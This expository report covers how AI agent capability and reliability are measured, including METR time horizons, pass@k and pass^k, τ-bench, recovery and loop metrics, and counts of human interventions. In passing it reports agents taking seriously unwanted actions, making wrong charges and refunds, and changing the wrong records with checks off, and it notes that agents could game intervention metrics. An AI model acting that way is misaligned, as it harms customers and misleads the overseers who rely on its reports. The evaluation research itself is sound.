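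METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It presented new results on abilities that matter for AI research, and added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the 2025 study's rate. If the faster pace held, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would reach 167 hours in a little over seven months.

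The agents did worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and found no use for. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Developers can train models on programming and maths by checking large numbers of answers automatically. Choosing a research direction is harder to check this way because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

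These results make it risky to apply the working-week figure to research as a whole. A researcher may spend a week writing code that a program can test, or a week deciding which experiment is worth running, and an agent's horizon on the first kind of work is weak evidence of its horizon on the second.

### How precise the estimates are

The main weakness of version 1.1 was that it had few long tasks. None took more than 30 hours, so there was little data for the upper part of a strong agent's curve. In its March analysis, METR tested the effect of leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available. For most models the 50% horizon hardly changed, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Much of the difference came from four research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.5 had passed these between 0% and 50% of the time, whereas Opus 4.6 passed three every time and the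 fourth 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

METR responds that the growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. If the set happens to contain unusually easy long tasks, every strong model benefits, so the error partly cancels out when METR compares models. This is a good argument as long as the error is similar at every task length. If only the long tasks were too easy, only the newest models would benefit, and the error could distort the trend.

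The human times are another source of error. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours, and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length can put it among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

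METR also leaves failed human attempts out of the calculation. In the 2025 study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks that took longer than about a minute. Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, just as leaving out cut-off runs makes an agent look faster. METR excluded the failed attempts partly because some of them had problems unrelated to the task's length, such as a person using forbidden AI tools.

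In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which supports METR's claim about the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

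The choice of curve matters less than these problems, though it can have odd effects. METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the logistic curve, a strong agent almost never fails a very easy task. Opus 4.6 did fail some, which made the fitted curve less steep and raised the estimate for long tasks. Across the reasonable curves that METR tried, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most of these estimates were inside the published confidence interval, which is so wide that a 20% difference between two models means very little.

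### Whose time, and on what work

How long a task takes can depend heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of real problems from METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

METR accepts this and recommends thinking of the human in its comparisons as a new employee or freelancer. Agents solved the internal problems about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. The horizon is therefore a reasonable guide for a company deciding whether to give self-contained work to an agent or a freelancer. But an agent with an eight-hour horizon will probably save an experienced employee less than a day per task.

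The tasks are also mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic grading. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent works. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8%, even for tasks of the same length. They found that success rates rose at a similar pace on the more and less messy tasks, but their evidence covered only the milder half of the scale.

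Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger in practice. He compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios are less damaging to METR than they look. Naam converted his horizons from scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so any error in the conversion adds to the gap. If the companies measured task length by the time their own staff would need, the difference between contractors and maintainers could also account for much of the gap. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew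 much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, is harder to reconcile with METR's view, because a fixed difference between types of work would not slow the growth. Four months is a short time, but if the gap keeps growing, the doubling time on METR's tasks will be a poor forecast of how quickly agents take over research.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

Many companies would want an agent to succeed far more often than 50% or even 80% of the time. The formula gives a 99% horizon for any agent, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be 3.6 minutes with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, about 10 minutes with Ord's constant failure rate, and about 20 seconds with the shallower slope that METR's figures imply for Opus 4.6.

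METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one properly would require many more tasks, most of them very short. An agent would have to pass about 300 different tasks of similar length without a failure before an evaluator could say with 95% confidence that its success rate was at least 99%. Faulty tasks would also distort the result, since even a perfect agent would score 98% if one task in 50 were impossible.

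METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. In the 2025 study, their doubling times were 212 and 213 days. But METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Even if METR is right, this would cover only the rate of growth, so a company that needs 99% reliability on ten-minute jobs would still have to test the agent on those jobs.

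## Retries: repeated runs and recovery within a run

A success rate of 50% doesn't show whether it is worth running the agent again. If the agent always fails the same half of the tasks, a second attempt is wasted. If it has an even chance on every task, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success to 75%.

People use the word "retry" for several events. An agent may repeat a tool call that returned an error. It may notice its own mistake and fix it before the run ends, which evaluators call recovery. Or a person or program may start a fresh run of the whole task. In the flight example, "one retry" would mean a repeated tool call, but it could also describe an agent that searched for the wrong date and corrected it, or a traveller who had to start again.

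### Repeated tool calls

Tools often fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a busy server. Suppose a run needs ten tool calls, and each call has a 20% chance of failing. An agent that never repeats a call gets through all ten only 0.8^10 = 11% of the time. If it repeats each failed call once, both attempts at a step fail only 4% of the time, and the agent gets through the run 0.96^10 = 66% of the time. Allowing a second repeat raises this to 92%.

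This assumes that failures are independent. If the agent's password has expired, repeating the call will fail again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe how a good research assistant would respond when a search service is unavailable. It repeats the search after a short pause, switches to another search engine if that fails, and mentions in its report that one source was missing. A worse agent might take the error to mean there was nothing to find.

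Counts of repeated calls are hard to compare between agents because some harnesses retry failed calls before the model sees an error. Rabanser and colleagues instead measure how tool failures affect an agent's success. They make tools fail on purpose and divide the agent's success rate during these failures by its normal success rate. An agent that normally passes 60% of its runs and still passes 54% when tools fail would score 0.9. Most of the 15 models they tested scored high, so ordinary tool failures seem to be a fairly small problem for recent agents. They caution that the failures they introduced cover only part of what agents encounter in real use.

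### At least one success, or success every time

Evaluators use two measures for fresh runs of the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. When k = 1, both equal the success rate.

To estimate them, the evaluator runs the task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The number of ways to choose k runs out of n is C(n,k). If the evaluator picked k of the n runs at random, the chance that all of them had failed would be C(n−c,k)/C(n,k), and the chance that all had passed would be C(c,k)/C(n,k). This gives

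pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k)

pass^k = C(c,k)/C(n,k)

Suppose an agent passes four of six runs of a task, and k is 2. There are 15 pairs of runs. Only one pair has two failures, so pass@2 is 14/15, or 93%. Six pairs have two successes, so pass^2 is 6/15, or 40%. The evaluator calculates both metrics for every task and averages each one across tasks.

Calculating pass@2 as 1 − (2/6)² = 89% and pass^2 as (4/6)² = 44% from the observed success rate of 4/6 is simpler, but it gives biased estimates. The observed rate is uncertain, and raising an uncertain rate to a power introduces bias. On average, this method makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high, and the bias is largest when there are few runs.

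The estimator for pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. Earlier researchers had generated exactly k programs per problem and counted the problems with at least one correct program, but the results of this method vary a lot by chance. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs for each of 164 problems and used the estimator for every k up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100.

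They also found that the best temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, depends on k. For one of the smaller models, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1, while 0.8 gave the best pass@100, because a more varied set of programs is more likely to include a correct one. A developer who tunes an agent for a high pass@100 may therefore make it less consistent.

### τ-bench

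*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where a company needs the agent to handle the same request correctly every time. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools that read and change a database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. For example, one customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but if only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves her more money.

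Each task is designed to have only one correct final database, given the company's policy and the customer's wishes. A run passes if the database matches it and the agent's messages include whatever information the customer needed, such as the amount saved. The customer's wording changes from run to run but the request stays the same, so pass^k also measures whether the agent can handle different phrasings.

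The best agent in the original test used GPT-4o. It passed 61.2% of its runs in the shop, but its pass^8 there was below 25%. The result is now dated, but it showed why consistency is worth measuring. If the agent had had a 61.2% chance of success on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its failures must have been concentrated in some tasks while it was fairly dependable on others.

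Other researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Pass^k is especially sensitive to grading errors, because a single false failure makes the whole set of runs count as a failure. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of good runs at random, a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of 0.95^8 = 66%. False passes inflate pass@k in the same way. If the grader wrongly passes 5% of bad runs at random, an agent that never succeeds would have a pass@8 of 34%.

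The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as when a support agent asks someone to change a setting on their phone (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

### What an average hides

Two hypothetical agents both pass 60% of their runs. The first has a 60% chance of passing each task, while the second always passes 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest. The table also includes a third agent, modelled on METR's finding that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This agent is assumed to have a 50% chance of passing each mixed task.

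| Agent | Success rate | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Always passes 60% of tasks, always fails the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A third always, a third never, a third at 50% | 50% | 66% | 34% |

If an agent with a 60% success rate has the same chance on every task, running it several times will nearly always produce a good result, as long as someone can tell which result is good. If it always fails the same tasks, repeating them is useless, but the company can find out which tasks these are and give them to people. The agent modelled on GPT-5 falls between these two cases. Five attempts would raise its success rate from 50% to 66%, with almost all of the gain coming in the first two or three.

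A small number of runs can make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a true success rate of 61% on a task would pass all six of METR's runs about 5% of the time, so GPT-5 may occasionally fail some of the tasks it passed in all six runs. Detecting rare failures requires many more runs per task, even though extra runs do little to make the overall success rate more precise.

### When pass@k is a fair measure

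Pass@k matches what a user gets only when someone can recognise the successful run. Chen and colleagues interpret it as the result of letting an oracle, which knows the hidden tests, pick the best of k programs. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each. With 100 programs per problem, it solved 77.5% when the oracle chose. It solved 44.5% when the researchers used one more realistic method, keeping the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token. Most of the improvement from repetition therefore depended on having the tests.

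Some tasks have a reliable check. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof, and a user can see whether a lost file is back in its folder. But a user who asks for a market report usually can't tell which of ten versions has the right figures without redoing much of the research. In that case, pass@1 is a better guide than pass@10 to what the user will get, even if one of the ten versions is excellent.

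An unreliable check can remove most of the benefit of retrying. The grader in the earlier example passes 95% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, so about two-thirds of its passes are false for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. That agent's pass@10 is 65%, but if it repeats the task until the grader accepts a run, with a limit of ten runs, the user gets a correct result only 33% of the time. Raising the limit would hardly help, since the grader already accepts a run within ten attempts 96% of the time.

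A harness that automatically restarts failed runs can also turn an ordinary completion rate into an unlabeled pass@k. If one agent gets three attempts and another gets one, their rates aren't comparable. The evaluator should report both the success rate on the first attempt and the rate after all attempts. The resources needed to check each attempt also matter.

### Side effects of trying again

Repeated attempts also need to be harmless. In a test, the evaluator restores the database before each run, which erases the effects of any earlier failure, but at a real airline a ticket booked for the wrong day would still be booked when the agent tried again. Yao and colleagues rejected a method in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and starts again, because a real agent has only one chance to serve the customer.

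Even repeating a tool call can be risky. If an agent sends a payment request and gets no reply, the request may never have arrived, or the payment may have gone through and the confirmation been lost. Suppose 2% of requests get no reply, and in half of those cases the payment has gone through. An agent that always repeats the request will charge 1% of customers twice, while one that never does will leave 1% of bills unpaid.

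The agent can avoid both errors by checking the account before it tries again. Many payment systems also let the sender attach a unique identifier to a request, and they ignore any repeat with the same identifier. Programmers call such a request idempotent, because sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. This protects against duplicate payments within a run, but a fresh run may well create a new identifier, and the system would then treat its request as a separate payment.

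Some actions can't be repeated. In τ-bench's online shop, the agent can process only one exchange per order, so it has to find out every item the customer wants to exchange before it uses the exchange tool. When one customer wanted to exchange two items, GPT-4o exchanged one of them straight away. It could not then have exchanged the other, even if it had noticed its mistake.

The risk of harm also increases with the number of runs. OpenAI found about one seriously unwanted action in 400 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. If every run carried that risk, the chance of at least one such action in ten runs would be about one in 40. A user who picks the best of ten results might never look at the logs of the other nine runs, which could have caused damage.

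Researchers know less about these side effects than about success rates, partly because tests on live apps, such as GraceBench, leave out payments and orders. Rabanser and colleagues used a simulated airline, where they could count wrong charges and refunds, and found that these were the most common rule violation among the models they tested. But their results don't show how many of these errors came from repeated actions, and a wrong amount can also come from bad arithmetic.

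### The reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University defined twelve metrics to measure reliability separately from success. The metrics cover four properties that industries such as aviation and nuclear power look for in a safe system.

| Property | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and use similar resources |
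| Robustness | How much success drops when tools fail, data formats and tool interfaces change, or someone rewords the instruction |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm could result when it does |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that tests web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which meant that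 much of the remaining variation came from sources such as tiny differences in how chips carry out calculations.

Outcome consistency was low to modest for all models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order. Their computing use also varied a lot between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, which makes it hard for a company to predict its costs even if the agent succeeds every time.

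The models usually handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. On GAIA, an agent that understood the new wording slightly differently could start a different web search and move further from the answer with each step. Newer models broke fewer rules than older ones and judged their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

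The study concludes that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The combined reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The score leaves out safety so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster.

How much this says about consistency depends on the formula. If p is the share of runs that pass a task, the task's outcome consistency is

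(2p − 1)²

The score for a task is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes half the time. The researchers average the score over all tasks. Of the two imaginary agents that pass 60% of their runs, the one with a 60% chance of passing each task scores 0.04, and the one that always passes the same tasks scores 1.

The formula deliberately scores consistent failure as perfect consistency, which makes trends hard to interpret. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now passes it half the time has improved, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0. Its pass^5 would have risen from 0% to 3%. This scoring may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task, but smaller models may also fail more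 tasks every time. The researchers give consistent failure as the likely reason why some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks. The evidence that agents are inconsistent is therefore stronger than the evidence that their consistency has barely improved.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Its authors acknowledge these limits and add that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is not much use.

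*New Paper*, a summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan of an earlier draft, gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. That range may no longer be right, because the final paper acknowledges a mistake in an earlier version's calculation. In the summary, the three also say they think reliability could stop mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work only if agents succeeded 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach those rates. Even at 99.9%, an agent that handles 1,000 customers a day would fail about one of them daily.

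### Easy questions, answered every time

Newer models than those in the Princeton study still show a gap between answering correctly once and answering correctly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each built from one original question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they could get at least one answer right in every family. But their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family.

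Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 92.4% on the stricter measure. The weakest model's rate of getting at least one answer right was 80.1 percentage points higher than its rate of getting them all right.

A low error rate can explain most of the gap for the best models. If a model has a 97% chance on each question and its errors are independent, it will get all four right 0.97^4 = 89% of the time, which is close to the observed average. If the errors were concentrated in a few families that the model always got wrong, the stricter score would stay near 97%. So the best models' mistakes seem to be scattered, and it would be hard to avoid them by keeping the models away from certain questions.

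These are questions rather than agent tasks, and the four questions in a family differ, so the stricter score reflects both variation between attempts and sensitivity to changes in the question. An agent also has chances to correct itself that a single answer doesn't offer. Still, an agent that reads dozens of screens in a run depends on getting such easy things right every time, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception.

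### Recovery within a run

An agent that recovers well can make many mistakes and still finish the task. To measure recovery, the evaluator has to know when the agent went wrong and when it got back on course. For phone agents, Zhang and colleagues use GraceBench's maps of the valid routes through each app to label each step as following a valid route, leaving it, returning to it or changing nothing.

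From these labels they calculate several measures:

- The deviation rate is the share of steps that leave the route.
- The recovery rate is the share of deviations after which the agent returns to a valid route.
- The recovery delay is the average number of steps from the start of a deviation to the return, counting only deviations that ended in a return.
- The loop burden is the share of steps that the agent spends repeating itself without progress, counting only runs that contain a loop.

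They also combine the rate and delay into a score for recovery ability. A deviation scores 1 if the agent returns after one step, 1/2 after two, 1/3 after three, and 0 if it never returns. Suppose an agent leaves the route three times, returning once after one step, once after two steps and once not at all. Its recovery rate is 67%, its delay is 1.5 steps and its recovery ability is (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

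The table shows results for five of the eleven models when the instruction stated only the goal and any necessary constraints. Each run had a limit of 15 actions.

| Model | Passed | Deviation rate | Recovery rate | Recovery delay | Loop burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 19% | 58% | 1.8 steps | 47% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 63% | 13% | 71% | 1.7 steps | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 38% | 21% | 86% | 1.5 steps | 55% |
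| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 29% | 68% | 1.6 steps | 75% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15% | 51% | 80% | 2.0 steps | 46% |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed the most tasks of the eleven models but had the lowest recovery rate. UI-TARS recovered from 80% of its deviations but passed only 15% of its runs, because about half of its steps deviated from the route.

The recovery rates don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is bad at correcting itself, because each model's rate depends on the mistakes it makes. A strong agent avoids many easy mistakes, so those it does make may be harder to undo. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have reached some goals by routes that weren't on the map. Its average partial credit for following the required route was 63%, slightly below its pass rate, which is possible only if some of its successful runs skipped part of that route. In such runs, GraceBench could count a deviation without a recovery even though nothing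 had gone wrong. A fairer test would put every agent in the same faulty situation and check which ones recover.

A quick return to the route seems to help. Zhang and colleagues compared runs of the same task in which the agent had left the route at a similar point, after similar progress. When the agent returned within three steps, 26% of the runs succeeded, compared with 13% when it didn't. That may be partly because some mistakes are both quicker to fix and less harmful. Even among the 1,301 runs in which the agent recovered from every deviation, only 31% succeeded.

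A completion rate doesn't show whether an agent went off course and recovered before finishing a task. Just over half of the 1,294 successful runs in GraceBench contained at least one deviation or loop. For many tasks these hardly matter, because a wrong turn in a menu adds a few seconds. But in an app where a wrong tap sends a message or deletes a photo, a company would want to know how often the agent went off course before succeeding.

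### Persistent or stuck

A high number of retries can be a good or a bad sign, because the count doesn't show whether the agent learned from its earlier attempts. An agent that can't find a flight may try a nearby airport, another date and then a different website. Another agent may also retry three times, but only by pressing the same unresponsive button.

A low number can also mean two things: that nothing went wrong, or that the agent gave up at the first error. On harder GAIA tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions, which they describe as a "try harder" strategy. The models' success rates still fell as the tasks got harder. The extra actions may have kept them from falling further, but the number of actions alone isn't enough to tell.

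Loops are better evidence that an agent is stuck, because they include only repetition without progress. In GraceBench, loops appeared in 65% of failed runs but only 21% to 27% of successful ones, depending on the instruction style. That works out to a success rate of about 16% for runs with a loop and about 54% for runs without one. Stopping a run as soon as the harness detects a loop could therefore save a lot of computing, but it could also have prevented nearly a quarter of the successes, since about 310 of the 1,294 successful runs contained a loop.

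Telling the agent that it is repeating itself, or stopping it only after several loops, would be less drastic. An evaluator can choose a limit by checking existing run logs for how often agents still succeed after two, three or four repeats of the same action. If an action changes nothing on the screen and almost never works after the third attempt, there is little reason to allow a fourth. Waiting for a slow page to load needs a separate limit, since repeating the same action until the page appears may be correct.

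## Counting human interventions

A completion rate can include tasks that a person helped the agent finish, so evaluators also count human interventions, though they have not agreed on what to count.

### Kinds of intervention

The five main kinds of intervention make different demands on the person.

| Kind | Who starts it | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent or its harness | Reading a proposal and judging whether it is safe |
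| Answer to a help request | The agent | Remembering or finding out what the agent needs to know |
| Correction | The person | Watching closely enough to notice a mistake, then explaining it |
| Interruption | The person | Watching, and sometimes losing the work in progress |
| Takeover | Either | Working out what the agent has done, then finishing the task |

*HAS-Bench* sorts interventions by what they affect rather than how they are worded. Clarification supplies information that the agent lacks, feedback evaluates something it has produced, and control determines whether an action goes ahead and who carries it out. For example, "Do not send that message" is control if the message is about to go out, while a complaint that the draft is too informal is feedback. Either the agent or the person can start any of the three.

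These kinds of intervention don't form a scale from little help to a lot. *DelegateEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents that deal with clients on someone's behalf, points out that a person who reviews a document has not given permission to send it. It also requires evaluators to keep a record of the results after a takeover and the time the takeover took. If they dropped those runs, an agent could improve its score by handing its hardest tasks to a person.

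### Four definitions, four numbers

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, measure the share of trials that needed any human action after the initial request, including approvals and choices between records with similar names. They tested an assistant for business software on 25 scenarios. The intervention rate was 32% with the assistant's safety checks on and 0% with most of them off, partly because the software then approved its own actions within 10 milliseconds. With most checks off, the assistant needed no human action but completed only 68% of the tasks, compared with 92% with them on, and twice changed the wrong record. The test was small, with one trial per scenario, and Sohail and Haider designed many of the scenarios to cause trouble.

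*HAS-Bench* instead divides the number of human steps by the total number of steps. In *SEA-Eval*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) count corrections, rollbacks and other interventions that the user starts. Their benchmark is for agents that remember earlier tasks. They expect the count to fall as the agent learns a user's preferences, but it could also fall because the user has stopped checking the agent's work.

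The fourth definition comes from *AIPC* (2026), in which Su, Wu and colleagues at Qualcomm had agents convert AI models to run on the company's chips. Their list of metrics describes the count as the number of points that required human correction, but their notes on the data describe it as how often the agent reported completion or failure and asked for confirmation, or asked a person to make a decision.

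The cancelled flight example shows how much these definitions differ. After the instruction, the run log has five entries, including the traveller's approval. In a variant that also has five entries, the agent asks for nothing, and the traveller interrupts to correct the date.

| Definition | Traveller approves when asked | Traveller corrects the date unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps taken by a person (*HAS-Bench*) | 20% | 20% |
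| Share of trials with any human action (Sohail and Haider) | 100% | 100% |
| Corrections and other actions started by the user (Jiang and colleagues) | 0 | 1 |
| Requests by the agent for confirmation or a decision (Su and colleagues) | 1 | 0 |

An agent that asks permission for everything would do well under Jiang and colleagues' definition and badly under Su and colleagues'. Results can differ even under a single definition. *HAS-Bench* reports a human share for GPT-4.1 on coding tasks of 32% in one place and 22% in another, although the setup appears to be the same.

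### Choosing a rate

After deciding what to count, the evaluator has to choose a denominator, such as tasks, hours or actions. Suppose an agent does ten tasks in five hours of working time, takes 400 actions and needs five interventions. All five may occur in one difficult task or in five different tasks.

| Measure | All five in one task | One in each of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per task | 0.5 | 0.5 |
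| Interventions per hour of agent work | 1 | 1 |
| Interventions per 100 actions | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Mean working time between interventions | 60 min | 60 min |
| Tasks with no intervention | 90% | 50% |

In the first case, a manager could leave nine tasks to the agent and give the tenth to a person. In the second, someone has to be available for half of the tasks. The first four measures are the same in both cases, so a report should also give the share of tasks with no intervention.

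These rates, like a plain count, don't measure the person's effort. The minutes the person spent are a closer measure, but the evaluator has to record them, including any spent watching without stepping in.

Rates per hour also favour slow agents. Su and colleagues describe three runs in which Qwen 3.5 Coder converted the same image-recognition model. One run had one intervention in 120 minutes (0.5 per hour), another had one in 25 minutes (2.4 per hour), and the third had three in 53 minutes (3.4 per hour). The 120-minute run had the lowest rate even though the agent's first attempt failed and a person had to guide the repair. Rates per 100 actions have a similar flaw, because an agent can lower its rate by taking unnecessary actions.

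When there are no interventions, the mean time between them is undefined, but the evaluator can still put an upper limit on their rate. If an agent works for 60 hours without an intervention, the true rate is below 3/60 per hour, or one every 20 hours, with 95% confidence. This assumes that interventions occur at a constant average rate.

### How many robots one person can run

Robotics researchers faced the same problem when they wanted one operator to control several robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich introduced fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once. They derive it from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get it back on course.

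Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and the person is busy with it for IT. It therefore takes up IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time. The fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one person can run 20/4 + 1 = 6 robots. While the person helps one, the other five work. If the person also needs a minute to work out what each robot has been doing, the interaction time rises to 5 minutes and the fan-out, the number of robots one person can run, falls to 5.

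The formula assumes that the robots need attention one at a time, but real requests overlap. If the 20 and 4 minutes are averages of times that vary at random (with exponential distributions), a standard queueing calculation shows that, on average, about four of the six robots are working and one is waiting for the person. For this reason, later researchers, including Mary Cummings, added waiting time to the formula.

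Fan-out applies fairly directly to someone who supervises several software agents. Halving the time each intervention takes allows as many extra agents as doubling the time between interventions. But the calculation assumes that the person knows when an agent needs attention. An agent that stops to ask only loses time while it waits, whereas one that carries on with a wrong assumption may do damage that nobody has noticed.

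### Disengagements in California

The best-known public intervention count comes from self-driving cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test such cars on public roads to report disengagements every year. A disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. The companies also report the circumstances of each disengagement and the miles driven, so anyone can calculate miles per disengagement.

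Newspapers used miles per disengagement to rank the companies. In the reports for 2019, Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, with about 18,000 miles against 13,000. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles, with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million. The 95% confidence interval for Baidu runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

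The comparison would have been unfair even with more miles, because a car on a quiet suburban road needs less help than one in central San Francisco. Companies also have to judge whether safety required a takeover, and they may judge differently. A ranking gives them a reason to test on easy roads, or to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. Waymo and its competitor Cruise objected publicly to the comparison in early 2020. The reports cover only testing, so they exclude a company's commercial driverless trips.

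In April 2025, the department proposed rules that would replace the disengagement count with reports of failures that affect driving and of events such as hard braking and vehicles getting stuck in traffic. Evaluators of AI agents can likewise report what went wrong at each intervention, along with the total number of interventions. A company can still use the total to track its own agent over time if the tasks and the rules for intervening stay the same.

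### Needed and actual interventions

A count of interventions includes some unnecessary ones and leaves out those that should have happened but didn't. In its first California report, Google listed 69 cases in which a test driver had taken over for safety. Its engineers replayed them in a simulator and found that the car would have hit something in 13. The other takeovers weren't necessarily mistakes, since a driver shouldn't wait until a collision is certain, but the replay shows how much the count depends on the driver's caution.

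Suppose an evaluator examines 200 points in an agent's run logs at which a person could have stepped in.

| | Intervention needed | Intervention not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Person stepped in | 15 (justified) | 10 (needless) |
| Person did not step in | 5 (missed) | 170 (rightly left alone) |

Precision is the share of actual interventions that were needed, and recall is the share of needed interventions that took place:

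precision = justified / (justified + needless) = 15/25 = 60%

recall = justified / (justified + missed) = 15/20 = 75%

If the person had stepped in only 10 times instead of 25, always for a good reason, precision would have risen to 100%. But recall would have dropped to 50%, with twice as many missed interventions. Su and colleagues' results include a likely missed intervention. MiniMax 2.5 took 113 minutes, with no recorded interventions, on a conversion that two other agents finished in 25 and 32 minutes, probably because it had drifted from the planned workflow.

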